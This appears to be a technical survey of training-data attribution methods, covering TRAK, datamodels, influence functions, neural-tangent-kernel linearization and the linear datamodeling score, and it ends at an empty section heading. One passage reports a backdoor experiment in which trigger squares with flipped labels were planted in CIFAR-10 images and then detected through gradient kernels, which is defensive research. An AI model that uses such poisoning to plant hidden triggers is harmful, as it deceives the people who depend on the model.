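# Random-projection kernel methods for training-data attribution: TRAK and its successors

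## What training-data attribution measures and how it is checked

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its effect on one chosen output of the trained model. For instance, when a classifier mislabels an image, the scores indicate which training images pushed the classifier towards the wrong label. Researchers have used these scores to explain predictions, find mislabeled or poisoned data, and choose training data.

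Random-projection kernel methods are one way to compute the scores without retraining the network for every change to the data. They treat the trained network as a linear model with its gradients as inputs, shrink those gradients with a random matrix and solve a small regression. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) sets out the family's reference method. The name stands for Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel, where the after kernel is a table of inner products between gradients at the end of training.

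Training-data attribution aims to measure how a model's output would have changed if its training data had been different. This is a causal effect, so a training image that looks very similar to the one under study may have had little influence on the output.

### Leave-one-out influence

The training set is $S = \{z_1, \dots, z_n\}$, where each $z_i$ is an input with its label. Training searches for parameters $\theta^*(S)$, a list of $d$ numbers, that minimize the sum of the losses $L(z_i;\theta)$ over the set. The query $z$ is the example whose output is being studied, usually from a test set. A model output function $f(z;\theta)$ maps the query and parameters to a single number, such as the loss on the query or the margin of the correct class over the others. The per-example gradient $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta)$ has $d$ entries, each giving the rate at which $f$ changes on that example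 as one parameter increases. For each query, an attribution method returns $n$ scores, $\tau(z)_1, \dots, \tau(z)_n$, one for each training example. Here, a positive score means that the training example raises $f$.

The most direct target for such a score is the leave-one-out influence,

$$f(z;\theta^*(S)) - f(z;\theta^*(S \setminus \{z_i\})),$$

the output with example $i$ in the training set minus the output after retraining without it. Measuring this for every example takes $n$ retrainings, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Even that would not be enough. Two training runs on identical data give different outputs if the initial weights or the order of the examples differ, and one example's effect easily disappears in that noise. In *LoRIF* (2026), a test of just 50 removals used 50 random seeds. Each seed needed one model with all the data and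 50 models that each lacked one example, which makes 2,550 training runs of the small language model GPT-2-small on only 1,024 text sequences.

Leave-one-out influence is noisy and can also miss the effects of groups of training examples, two weaknesses that *Under the Influence* (2026) lists. If the training set contains two copies of an image, removing one changes little because the other remains. Each copy then gets an influence near zero, even if removing both would change the model's output a lot.

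### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took out large random parts of the training set instead of single examples. They drew a random subset $S_j$ holding a fixed fraction of the data (often half), trained a network on it from scratch and recorded the output on the query. They also recorded which examples the subset contained, as an indicator vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$ of $n$ ones and zeros. After $m$ rounds they fitted a linear regression from the indicators to the outputs:

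$$\min_{w,\,w_0}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(w^\top \mathbf{1}_{S_j} + w_0 - f(z;\theta^*(S_j))\right)^2 + c\,\|w\|_1 .$$

The fitted predictor is the datamodel of the query, and the weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of training example $i$. The last term penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, with a strength $c$ tuned separately for each query. It pushes most weights to zero, because a prediction is expected to depend on few training examples. A fit to 300,000 models without the penalty had a higher error on new subsets than a fit to 10,000 with a tuned penalty.

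The approach is accurate because it makes no assumption about how training works. The regression uses outputs of networks actually trained on the altered data, and each example is present in about half of the runs, so its effect is averaged over many models. *DsDm* (2024), a paper on selecting training data, points out that with enough runs the weights converge to those of the best linear predictor. Even the best linear predictor could be inaccurate, but on new random subsets of CIFAR-10 the predicted margins correlated surprisingly well with the true ones, at above 0.99. That figure pools many queries, which inflates it because easy queries have larger margins than hard ones whatever the subset. But Ilyas and colleagues also found a strong linear relation within individual queries. When they removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, quite unlike the random halves in the regression, the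 predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 (again pooled).

Estimating datamodels requires training many networks. On CIFAR-10 the regression has 50,000 unknown weights, and each trained network gives one noisy equation for a given query, although the same networks can be reused for all queries. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on half-size subsets. Even at 17 seconds per network, this would take about 59 days on a single A100 graphics processor. Park and colleagues used up to 300,000 CIFAR-10 models to compute datamodels as a comparison for TRAK. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they estimated that a datamodel from 30,000 networks would take 525,000 processor-minutes, or about a year on one processor. They regard datamodels as an "oracle", meaning that they give very good answers but require more computation than almost anyone has available.

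### Influence functions

Influence functions replace retraining with calculus. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. Suppose that example $i$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss. The minimizing parameters then shift, at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^*)$ per unit of $\epsilon$. Removing the example altogether amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the shift by the slope of the query's output gives an estimate of the leave-one-out influence:

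$$\tau_{\mathrm{IF}}(z)_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^*).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z_i;\theta^*)$ is the direction in which the loss on the training example rises fastest. Training pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The matrix $H^{-1}$ converts that push into a change in the parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)$ converts that change into a change in the query's output. The factor $1/n$ is the weight of one example in the average. Park and colleagues print the formula without $1/n$ or the minus sign. Omitting $1/n$ doesn't affect the ranking of examples, but omitting the minus sign reverses it, because the formula as printed gives the effect of reducing an example's weight.

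$H$ is the Hessian, the $d$-by-$d$ matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $a$ changes as parameter $b$ changes. Where the loss curves steeply, a small change in the parameters quickly raises the average loss on the other training examples, so one example can shift the parameters only a little, but it can shift them much further in flat directions. An influence function therefore gives a larger score to an example that shifts the parameters in a flat direction, whereas a plain comparison of gradients ignores curvature.

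Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a logistic regression that recognizes handwritten digits. They retrained it without each of the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the real ones. Logistic regression suits the method because the derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks meet neither condition. At the parameters where their training stops, the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. In those directions, the inverse Hessian gives the estimated shift the wrong sign. A network with a million parameters also has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never formed the matrix and instead computed its products with vectors, which require much less computation.

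The Gauss–Newton matrix is the usual remedy for the negative eigenvalues. If the loss depends on the parameters only through the model output, $L(z_i;\theta) = \ell(f(z_i;\theta))$, then the chain rule splits each example's second derivatives into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta^2 L = \ell''(f)\,\nabla_\theta f\,\nabla_\theta f^\top + \ell'(f)\,\nabla_\theta^2 f .$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the part of the loss Hessian with $\ell''$ and drops the part with $\nabla_\theta^2 f$, which is the curvature of the network itself. This is equivalent to treating $f$ as a linear function of the parameters. The matrix, averaged over the training set, has no negative eigenvalues if $\ell$ is convex in $f$, and it requires no derivatives of the network beyond per-example gradients. Park and colleagues note that TRAK's score for a single model can be derived by putting the Gauss–Newton matrix into the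 influence function.

### The linear datamodeling score

A cheap score is of little use unless someone can check it, and leave-one-out retraining is too expensive and noisy to be a routine check. Park and colleagues therefore proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It starts by turning any attribution method into a predictor. For a subset $S'$ of the training set, the predicted output is the sum of the scores of the examples in it,

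$$g_\tau(z,S') = \sum_{i:\,z_i \in S'} \tau(z)_i .$$

The evaluator draws $m$ random subsets of equal size, retrains on each, and computes the Spearman rank correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ actual outputs. This correlation is the LDS for one query, and the method's LDS is the average over queries.

In a toy case, an attribution method gives four training examples the scores 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 and 0.2. The evaluator retrains the model on four subsets of two examples each.

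| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.8 | 4 | −0.3 | 4 |

The rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula gives $1 - 6 \cdot 2 / (4 \cdot 15) = 0.8$. The LDS depends only on the order of the sums, so a method can be wrong about the size of every effect and still score 1 if all its scores are off by the same factor. However, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a single disproportionate score can sharply lower the LDS. If the method had given example 4 a score of 5 instead of 0.2, the four sums would be 2.5, 1.0, 5.5 and 4.0, and the LDS would fall from 0.8 to 0.

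For the TRAK experiments, Park and colleagues sampled 100 random subsets, each half the size of the training set, and trained five models on each. They averaged the five outputs to reduce noise from random seeds, computed the Spearman correlation across the 100 subsets, and averaged the result over 2,000 random validation queries. The same 500 models can be used to test any number of methods. The protocol is practical where datamodels are not because it estimates one correlation per query rather than 50,000 separate weights. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) adopts the LDS for a similar reason, since thousands of leave-one-out runs would take too much computation.

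Some noise remains even with five models per subset. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much. Let $r$ be the variance in the output due to random seeds, divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With $R$ models per subset, the measured correlation is the noise-free correlation divided by $\sqrt{1 + r/R}$. This is exact for ordinary correlation, and rank correlation shrinks in a similar way. For small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the median $r$ was 3.43, so with five models a noise-free correlation of 0.40 would be measured as about 0.31. For the language model BERT on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, $r$ was only 0.19, so the correlation shrinks by about 2%. The shrinkage is much the same for methods tested on the same retrained models, so their order should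 mostly stay the same, but comparing an LDS on CIFAR-10 with one on QNLI is much less safe. Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation. With a correction for that bias, the paper's estimate was as accurate with 32 subsets as the ordinary estimate was with 96.

A deeper limitation is that summing scores assumes the effects of training examples add up, and sometimes they do not. Datamodels assume additivity from the start, and influence functions introduce it through a first-order approximation. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces what image generators learn, describes a case where additivity fails. In a set of face photographs, an attribute such as eyeglasses can appear in more than half of the images. A model that uses a random half of the set is still trained on many images with glasses, and the output changes sharply only once enough of those images are removed. A sum of fixed scores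 cannot reproduce such a threshold. If the chosen output is far from a linear function of which training examples are present, even a perfect attribution method has a ceiling on its LDS, which is one reason the choice of $f$ matters.

Attribution scores can also have a high LDS without showing how examples combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) illustrates this with Shapley values. An example's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders of adding the examples to the training set. One output might rise by 1 only when two particular examples are both present, while another rises by ½ for each of the two that is present. Each example's Shapley value is ½ in either case, so summing the values gives the same predictions for both outputs.

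Retraining large models on random subsets takes too much compute to be practical. *Concept-TRAK* estimates that training one barely adequate text-to-image model takes about 8 GPU-days, and an evaluation often needs 64 or more such models, or over 500 GPU-days in total. A check that needs less compute is to remove only the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the output changes as predicted. This tests the top of the ranking but not most of the other scores.

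### Precursors and the five steps of TRAK

TRAK builds on older techniques. Daryl Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) approximated the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression by taking a single Newton step from the fitted parameters towards the solution without that example. *Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) used random projection to speed up the calculation of Cook's distance, a classical measure of how far a regression's weights move when one sample is removed. The paper applied the method to malware detection, using over 2 million executable files with almost 100,000 features each. Deleting about 10% of the training files at random lowered accuracy from 99.47% to 99.45%, while deleting the same number of files with high influence scores lowered it to 90.24%. Both works dealt with regressions, and Koh and Liang extended influence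 estimates to neural networks in 2017.

Park and colleagues adapt Pregibon's shortcut to neural networks in five steps. They first linearize the model output around the trained parameters, which turns the network into a logistic regression with gradients as its inputs. They then use a random matrix to project each gradient from $d$ numbers to $k$. Next, they score every training example with a simplified form of Pregibon's formula and average over $M$ models trained on different random subsets of the training data. Finally, they set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

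## Replacing a trained network with a linear model of its gradients

Pregibon's formula for leaving out an example applies to logistic regression, where the output is a linear function of the parameters. The output of a neural network is not, so TRAK's first step replaces the trained network with an approximation that is linear in the parameters. This is a first-order Taylor expansion around the final parameters $\theta^*$:

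$$\hat f(z;\theta) = f(z;\theta^*) + \nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta - \theta^*).$$

The first term is the trained network's output. The second is the change in that output as the parameters move from $\theta^*$ to $\theta$, assuming the gradient stays constant. The model $\hat f$ is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Its output can still depend on the image in complicated ways, because the gradient does.

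### Logistic regression on gradients

Park and colleagues derive the method for a classifier with two classes. Each label $y_i$ is −1 or 1, and $f$ is the network's raw output before its conversion to a probability. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\left[1+\exp(-y_i f(z_i;\theta))\right].$$

Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta f(z_i;\theta^*)$ be the gradient of example $i$, and let $b_i = f(z_i;\theta^*) - g_i^\top\theta^*$ collect the parts of the expansion that do not depend on $\theta$. Then $\hat f(z_i;\theta) = \theta^\top g_i + b_i$, and the training problem becomes

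$$\min_\theta \sum_i \log\left[1+\exp\left(-y_i(\theta^\top g_i + b_i)\right)\right].$$

This is a logistic regression whose input for each example is a list of $d$ slopes instead of pixels or words. The bias $b_i$ is a known constant for each example, whereas an ordinary logistic regression fits a single bias for all of them. TRAK doesn't need to compute these constants, because they would only be used to get the predicted probabilities $p_i$, which it takes from the network itself. With a suitable choice of $f$, the derivation also covers classifiers with many classes.

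The regression would be of little use for attribution if its solution lay far from the network's parameters. Differentiating both losses at $\theta^*$ shows that it does not. The derivative of $\log[1+\exp(-yf)]$ with respect to $f$ is $-y(1-p)$, so the gradient of the network's training loss is

$$-\sum_i (1-p_i)\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(z_i;\theta^*).$$

At the trained parameters, the regression's loss has the same gradient as the network's loss, because the surrogate has the same outputs there (and so the same $p_i$) and the same slopes $g_i$. If training has brought this gradient to zero, the trained parameters also minimize the regression's loss, because that loss is convex. Solving the regression on the full training set therefore recovers the trained network's parameters.

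Real training satisfies this condition only approximately. Every $1-p_i$ is positive, so the sum cannot be exactly zero unless the gradients are linearly dependent, and in a network with far more parameters than examples they may well be independent. In that case neither loss has a minimum at finite parameters, and training stops when the gradient is small. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removes this difficulty. It adds the same term to both losses, so the argument still holds.

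The surrogate thus matches the network exactly at $\theta^*$, and all of its error lies in how it moves when the data change. The leading part of that error is

$$\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\nabla_\theta^2 f(z;\theta^*)\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

which grows with the square of the distance that the parameters move.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter returns $\theta^2$ on every training example and $\theta^3$ on the query, and training minimizes squared error on targets with an average of 4. The positive solution is $\theta^*=2$, and the query's output is 8. The surrogate returns $4+4(\theta-2)$ on the training examples and $8+12(\theta-2)$ on the query. Before any examples are removed, its outputs match the model's exactly. If removing a few examples lowers the average target to 3.9, retraining gives a query output of 7.702 and the surrogate predicts 7.700. If removing many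 examples lowers the average to 1, retraining gives 1 and the surrogate predicts −1.

A surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs without predicting how they would change if the training data were different. Attribution requires predicting this change, a goal that *MAGIC* (2025) calls "predictive data attribution". Much of the evidence cited for linearization concerns how well it reproduces outputs or test accuracy.

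### The neural tangent kernel

The theory behind the linear approximation concerns similarities between gradients. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two examples are by an inner product of their features. If the features are parameter gradients, the kernel is

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

One step of gradient descent on $x'$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\,\ell'(f(x'))\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$, where $\ell'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output. To first order, this changes the output on $x$ by $-\eta\,\ell'(f(x'))\,K(x,x')$, so when the kernel value $K(x,x')$ is large, a step on one example strongly affects the output on the other. A linear model trained on gradients can also compute its predictions from the kernel alone, as a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the training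 examples.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). For an ordinary network, it depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. They showed that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel stops depending on the random weights and stays constant throughout training, so the network behaves as a linear model of its initial gradients. With so many parameters, each has to move only very slightly to fit the data, a regime known as lazy training. According to *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), the result also requires a special scaling of the weights, an infinitesimal learning rate, unlimited training time and parameters that stay close to their initial values.

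A constant kernel also limits what a network can learn. The architecture determines the infinite-width kernel before training, so the kernel cannot adapt to the task. According to *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022), such a kernel does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot exploit low-dimensional structure, as when a label depends on only a few directions in the input. In practical networks, by contrast, gradients change during training so that examples become similar in ways that matter for the task, which is known as feature learning.

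This is why TRAK uses the after kernel, computed from gradients at the end of training. Gradients at initialization come from random weights and lack the features that the network later learned. An expansion around the initial weights would also have to stay accurate over the whole of training, while one around $\theta^*$ only has to reach the nearby parameters that slightly different data would have produced. However, *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) found that the initial kernel's alignment with the target labels is a good guide to which tasks are harder for a network to learn.

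### Kernel models compared with trained networks

Several studies from 2021 to 2023 fitted a new kernel model to a network's gradients and compared it with the network. Unlike TRAK's surrogate, these models leave out the term $f(z;\theta^*)$. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that a surrogate that kept it would trivially match the trained network's accuracy. The comparisons therefore show how much of what a network has learned is present in its gradients.

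Long (2021) named the after kernel in *Properties of the After Kernel*. He trained small networks, most with about 100,000 parameters, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, handwritten 5s from 6s, and photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. After between 0 and 200 passes through the data, he took the gradients and trained a support vector machine on them, which is a linear classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. Averaged over ten runs, the after kernel gave a much lower test error than the initial kernel for fully connected networks on the digits and for convolutional networks on cats and dogs. Most of the improvement came in the first few passes. For convolutional networks on the digits, the initial kernel was already good and training improved it little. These results support using the after kernel, but because Long tested accuracy, they don't show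 whether it predicts the effect of removing data.

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, used larger networks that others had trained on ImageNet. They computed the kernel at the pretrained weights, with a new random output layer, and used it to fit a regression to a different image task. They compared the regression with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network and with a linear model on the last layer's activations.

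| Task and network | Error of last-layer model | Error of gradient kernel | Error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |

The gradient kernel comes much closer to fine-tuning than the last layer does, but it still makes about 40% more errors than fine-tuning on Food-101. This comparison again measures accuracy, and it uses the kernel from the start of fine-tuning, whereas TRAK uses the one from the end.

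Matching accuracy is a weak standard, since two classifiers can each make 7% errors on different images. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*. They fitted a linear classifier to an after kernel and compared its probability for the correct class with the network's across test examples. They measured the correlation with Kendall's τ, which reflects how often two models put a pair of examples in the same order. Over eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, and a τ of 0.70 means agreement on about 85% of pairs. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.78. These scores depended partly on dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two gradients. Without that step, τ fell to 0.66 for ResNet-18 and from 0.81 to about 0.5 for BERT. Random projection to 10,240 dimensions lowered τ only slightly,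 to 0.74 for ResNet-18 and 0.80 for BERT.

Engel and colleagues tested how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs, and their attribution scores split an output into one contribution per training example. This contribution differs from the effect of removing the example, because refitting the classifier without it would change the other weights. Another of their experiments shows that a kernel can succeed in an application even when it produces a poor surrogate. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels so that the square would trigger a chosen label. On test images with the square, the kernel without length normalization produced a surrogate with a τ of only 0.13. Yet using the same kernel's nearest training examples to flag those images gave 99.99% precision and 99.97% recall.

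### Linearization in language-model fine-tuning

Among earlier studies, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* by Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) comes closest to testing how outputs change. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, using five random training sets for each task. A prompt turned each task into filling in a blank, for example with "great" or "terrible" for a film review.

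Kernel regression on the gradients at the pretrained weights reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per label, it scored 89.2% on the sentiment task SST-2, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 65.5% against 77.3%. Without a prompt, the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning reached 16 points on tasks where it was only 3 points with one.

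Malladi and colleagues checked directly whether fine-tuning is close to linear, since a kernel can perform well even when it is not. They inserted the fine-tuned parameters into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained model and measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the expansion recovered. They also compared the kernels before and after fine-tuning. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed both checks and the performance test. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, and the standard was generous, since recovering half of the improvement was enough to pass. Because the expansion was given the fine-tuned parameters, the experiment tests whether outputs change linearly between two known sets of parameters, but not whether a linear model can predict which parameters a different training set would produce.

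### Features that depend on the data

The surrogate keeps each example's gradient fixed when the training set changes. Actually retraining the network without some examples would change the features it learns, and therefore the gradients. The most direct evidence that this matters comes from Vyas and colleagues, who trained a convolutional network to separate dogs from horses in a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10 and measured how fast the test error fell as the training set grew. The error follows a power law, $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, so a larger $\beta$ means that additional data help more.

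| Model | Exponent β | Fall in error when the data double |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 19% |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 14% |
| Network's kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 12% |
| After kernel from 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 7% |
| After kernel from 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 7% |

Vyas and colleagues confirmed Long's finding in one respect: an after kernel from a network trained on $n$ examples is about as accurate as the network when fitted to the same $n$ examples. But if the kernel is held fixed while the amount of data changes, its error changes far less than the network's does. This is partly because the fixed kernel still benefits from training on all 16,000 or 64,000 examples, even when the regression uses only a few of them. When they fitted kernels to just 500 examples, accuracy kept rising as the network behind the kernel was trained on more data, up to about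 a million examples.

This is a serious but indirect warning for attribution. Vyas and colleagues measured average test error over large changes in the amount of data and fitted kernel models from scratch. TRAK starts from the trained network's output and ranks individual examples, so it could order their effects correctly even while underestimating their size. The warning applies more to removing half of the training set, as the LDS experiments do, than to removing one example.

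Earlier work had suggested that the kernel changes quickly in the first few passes and then settles. Vyas and colleagues plotted error and time on logarithmic scales and found that the kernel improved steadily through most of training. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) also found that the kernel kept changing in a ResNet trained on the ten-class version of the same data. The network's test loss fell faster than its after kernel predicted.

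*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that approximate influence estimates have often matched the results of retraining neural networks poorly. The exact influence function, which differentiates a test loss with respect to the weights on the training examples through the whole training run, predicts the effects of changing the data almost perfectly. It is a first-order approximation that assumes the output is nearly linear in the example weights, and it includes the effect of those weights on the features. TRAK also uses a first-order approximation, but assumes that the output is nearly linear in the parameters around $\theta^*$. The near-perfect results suggest that adding up the effects of individual examples often introduces little error, and that much of the error in methods that use less compute comes from how they estimate each effect. A theoretical analysis,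 *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), concludes that linearization can introduce substantial errors.

Researchers are still building surrogates from gradients. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) use gradients as features in a Gaussian process, a kernel model that also estimates its uncertainty. They score a group of training examples by how much the uncertainty about a query rises when the group is removed. They report competitive results on tests of counterfactual sensitivity, which supports using gradient features for attribution but does not isolate the error due to linearization.

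### When linearization is a good approximation

Among common settings, fine-tuning suits the linear model best, because a pretrained model often needs only small changes to its parameters. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025) describes the linear model as often failing at realistic widths but largely holding in fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues' results show that this depends on the task. The kernel did badly on TREC, a question-sorting task for which their prompt was just a colon. They suggest that an uninformative prompt forces the model to change more. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the distance from the pretrained parameters and prove bounds on the gap between the fine-tuned and linearized models. A strong penalty keeps the two closer but can make the fine-tuned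 model worse at its task.

Greater width also helps, but Vyas and colleagues note that the equivalence with the infinite-width kernel holds when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, and nearly all practical networks are narrower than that. In their experiments, networks with widths of 16 and 1,024 had almost the same exponents (0.276 and 0.279), both well above the infinite-width kernel's 0.213.

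The learning rate often has a clearer effect. *Is deeper better?* (2020) found that the test error of a wide network approaches that of its tangent kernel when the learning rate is small enough, while larger rates produce feature learning. Larger rates often work best in practice. Malladi and colleagues saw this with AG News, a news-sorting task. The kernel solved the task, but fine-tuning with the optimizer Adam did not behave linearly. They attribute this to the search for the best accuracy, which selected a larger learning rate even though a very small one would have been enough for the task. Adam also makes linear modeling harder because it rescales each parameter's update using past gradients. Their kernel for Adam covers only the early part of training, when Adam's updates depend mainly on the signs of the gradients.

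Convergence matters because the stationarity argument requires a gradient of zero. In Long's experiments, a support vector machine on the network's own gradients had a lower test error than the network for much of training, and the network caught up only late. Until then, fitting a linear model to the same gradients would have given different parameters. If training stops early, the surrogate still matches the network's outputs at $\theta^*$, but its optimum is elsewhere. Part of any change it predicts when training examples are removed could then come from training that the network never finished.

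## From the linear model to a score for each training example

The linear surrogate reduces attribution to finding how far the fitted parameters of a logistic regression move when one training example is removed. TRAK estimates this with Pregibon's approximation, which takes a single Newton step for each example instead of refitting the regression without it.

### One Newton step without the example

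Suppose that $f$ measures how strongly the model favors the correct class, so that $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-f(z_i)})$ and the labels disappear from the formulas. (If $f$ is the raw output of a two-class model, each score needs an extra factor of $y_i$, which Park and colleagues omit from their printed formula.) At the optimum $\theta^*$, the gradient of the regression's loss is zero:

$$-\sum_j (1-p_j)\,g_j = 0.$$

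The Hessian, taken here as a sum over examples and not an average, is

$$H = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,g_j g_j^\top .$$

Without example $i$, the other examples no longer balance. Their loss has the gradient $(1-p_i)g_i$ at $\theta^*$, so its minimum lies elsewhere. Newton's method approximates a loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature, then jumps to the minimum of the quadratic. One such step gives

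$$\theta^*_{-i} \approx \theta^* - H_{-i}^{-1}\,(1-p_i)\,g_i, \qquad H_{-i} = H - p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i g_i^\top .$$

In this form, every training example needs its own matrix inverse. The Sherman–Morrison formula avoids that, because it gives the inverse of a matrix minus a single outer product in terms of the original inverse. Here it yields

$$H_{-i}^{-1} g_i = \frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i .$$

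Multiplying the shift in the parameters by the query's gradient $g(z)$ gives the estimated leave-one-out influence:

$$f(z;\theta^*(S)) - f(z;\theta^*(S\setminus\{z_i\})) \approx \frac{g(z)^\top H^{-1} g_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

If training stopped before the gradient reached zero, the Newton step would have an additional term for the remaining gradient, but the formula leaves it out.

A Newton step is exact when the loss is quadratic. The step is approximate here because the curvature of the logistic loss changes with the parameters. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* finds that this error is small compared with the errors from linearization and projection.

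### Similarity, residual and leverage

The product $g(z)^\top H^{-1}g_i$ measures the similarity of the query and the training example as the inner product of their gradients after both are multiplied by $H^{-1/2}$. This multiplication, called whitening, changes coordinates so that the curvature is equal in every direction. It shrinks directions in which many training examples already constrain the parameters and stretches directions in which few do. Two gradients that are perpendicular before whitening may not be perpendicular afterwards.

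The residual $1-p_i$ is how far the model's probability for the correct label falls below 1. It determines how strongly the example affected the parameter updates at the end of training. For the same gradient, an example with $p_i=0.99$ has a fiftieth of the effect of one with $p_i=0.5$.

The denominator contains the leverage $h_i$, which is between 0 and 1. It measures how much of the curvature along the example's gradient comes from that example. Removing the example also removes this curvature, so the parameters move further than a step computed with the original Hessian. A leverage of ½ doubles the estimate. The leverages add up to the number of parameters in the regression, so they are small on average when there are many more examples than parameters.

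### TRAK's shortened formula

A large network usually has more parameters than training examples. The matrix $H$ then has no inverse, because $n$ gradients cannot span $d$ dimensions. Random projection shortens each gradient $g_i$ to $\phi_i$, with $k$ entries, and the inverse normally exists if $k$ is smaller than $n$. With the projected gradients as the rows of $\Phi$, the Hessian becomes $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$, where $R$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$. Park and colleagues simplify the formula further and define the score for a single model as

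$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q, \qquad \tau(z)_i = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

This keeps the whitened similarity and the residual but drops the weights $R$ and the leverage correction. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has $k^2$ entries, or 16 million for $k=4{,}000$, and needs to be inverted only once for all queries and training examples.

Park and colleagues omit the weights and the denominator because, they write, these terms had little effect on the estimates. They tested variants of the formula on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, with $k=2{,}000$.

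| Variant | LDS |
|---|---|
| TRAK's formula | 0.499 |
| With the leverage correction | 0.499 |
| With the weights $R$ | 0.403 |
| With both | 0.430 |
| Without the residual $1-p_i$ | 0.391 |
| Without the inverse matrix | 0.056 |

The leverage correction had little effect, as claimed, but restoring the weights lowered the LDS by about a fifth, even though the derivation calls for them. The inverse matrix is by far the most important part of the formula.

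The denominator often makes little difference because the average leverage is small. The leverages sum to $k$, so for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and $k=4{,}000$ their average is 0.08. A leverage of 0.08 raises a score by about 9%, and if all examples had the same leverage, the correction would not change their order.

### An influence function with Gauss–Newton curvature

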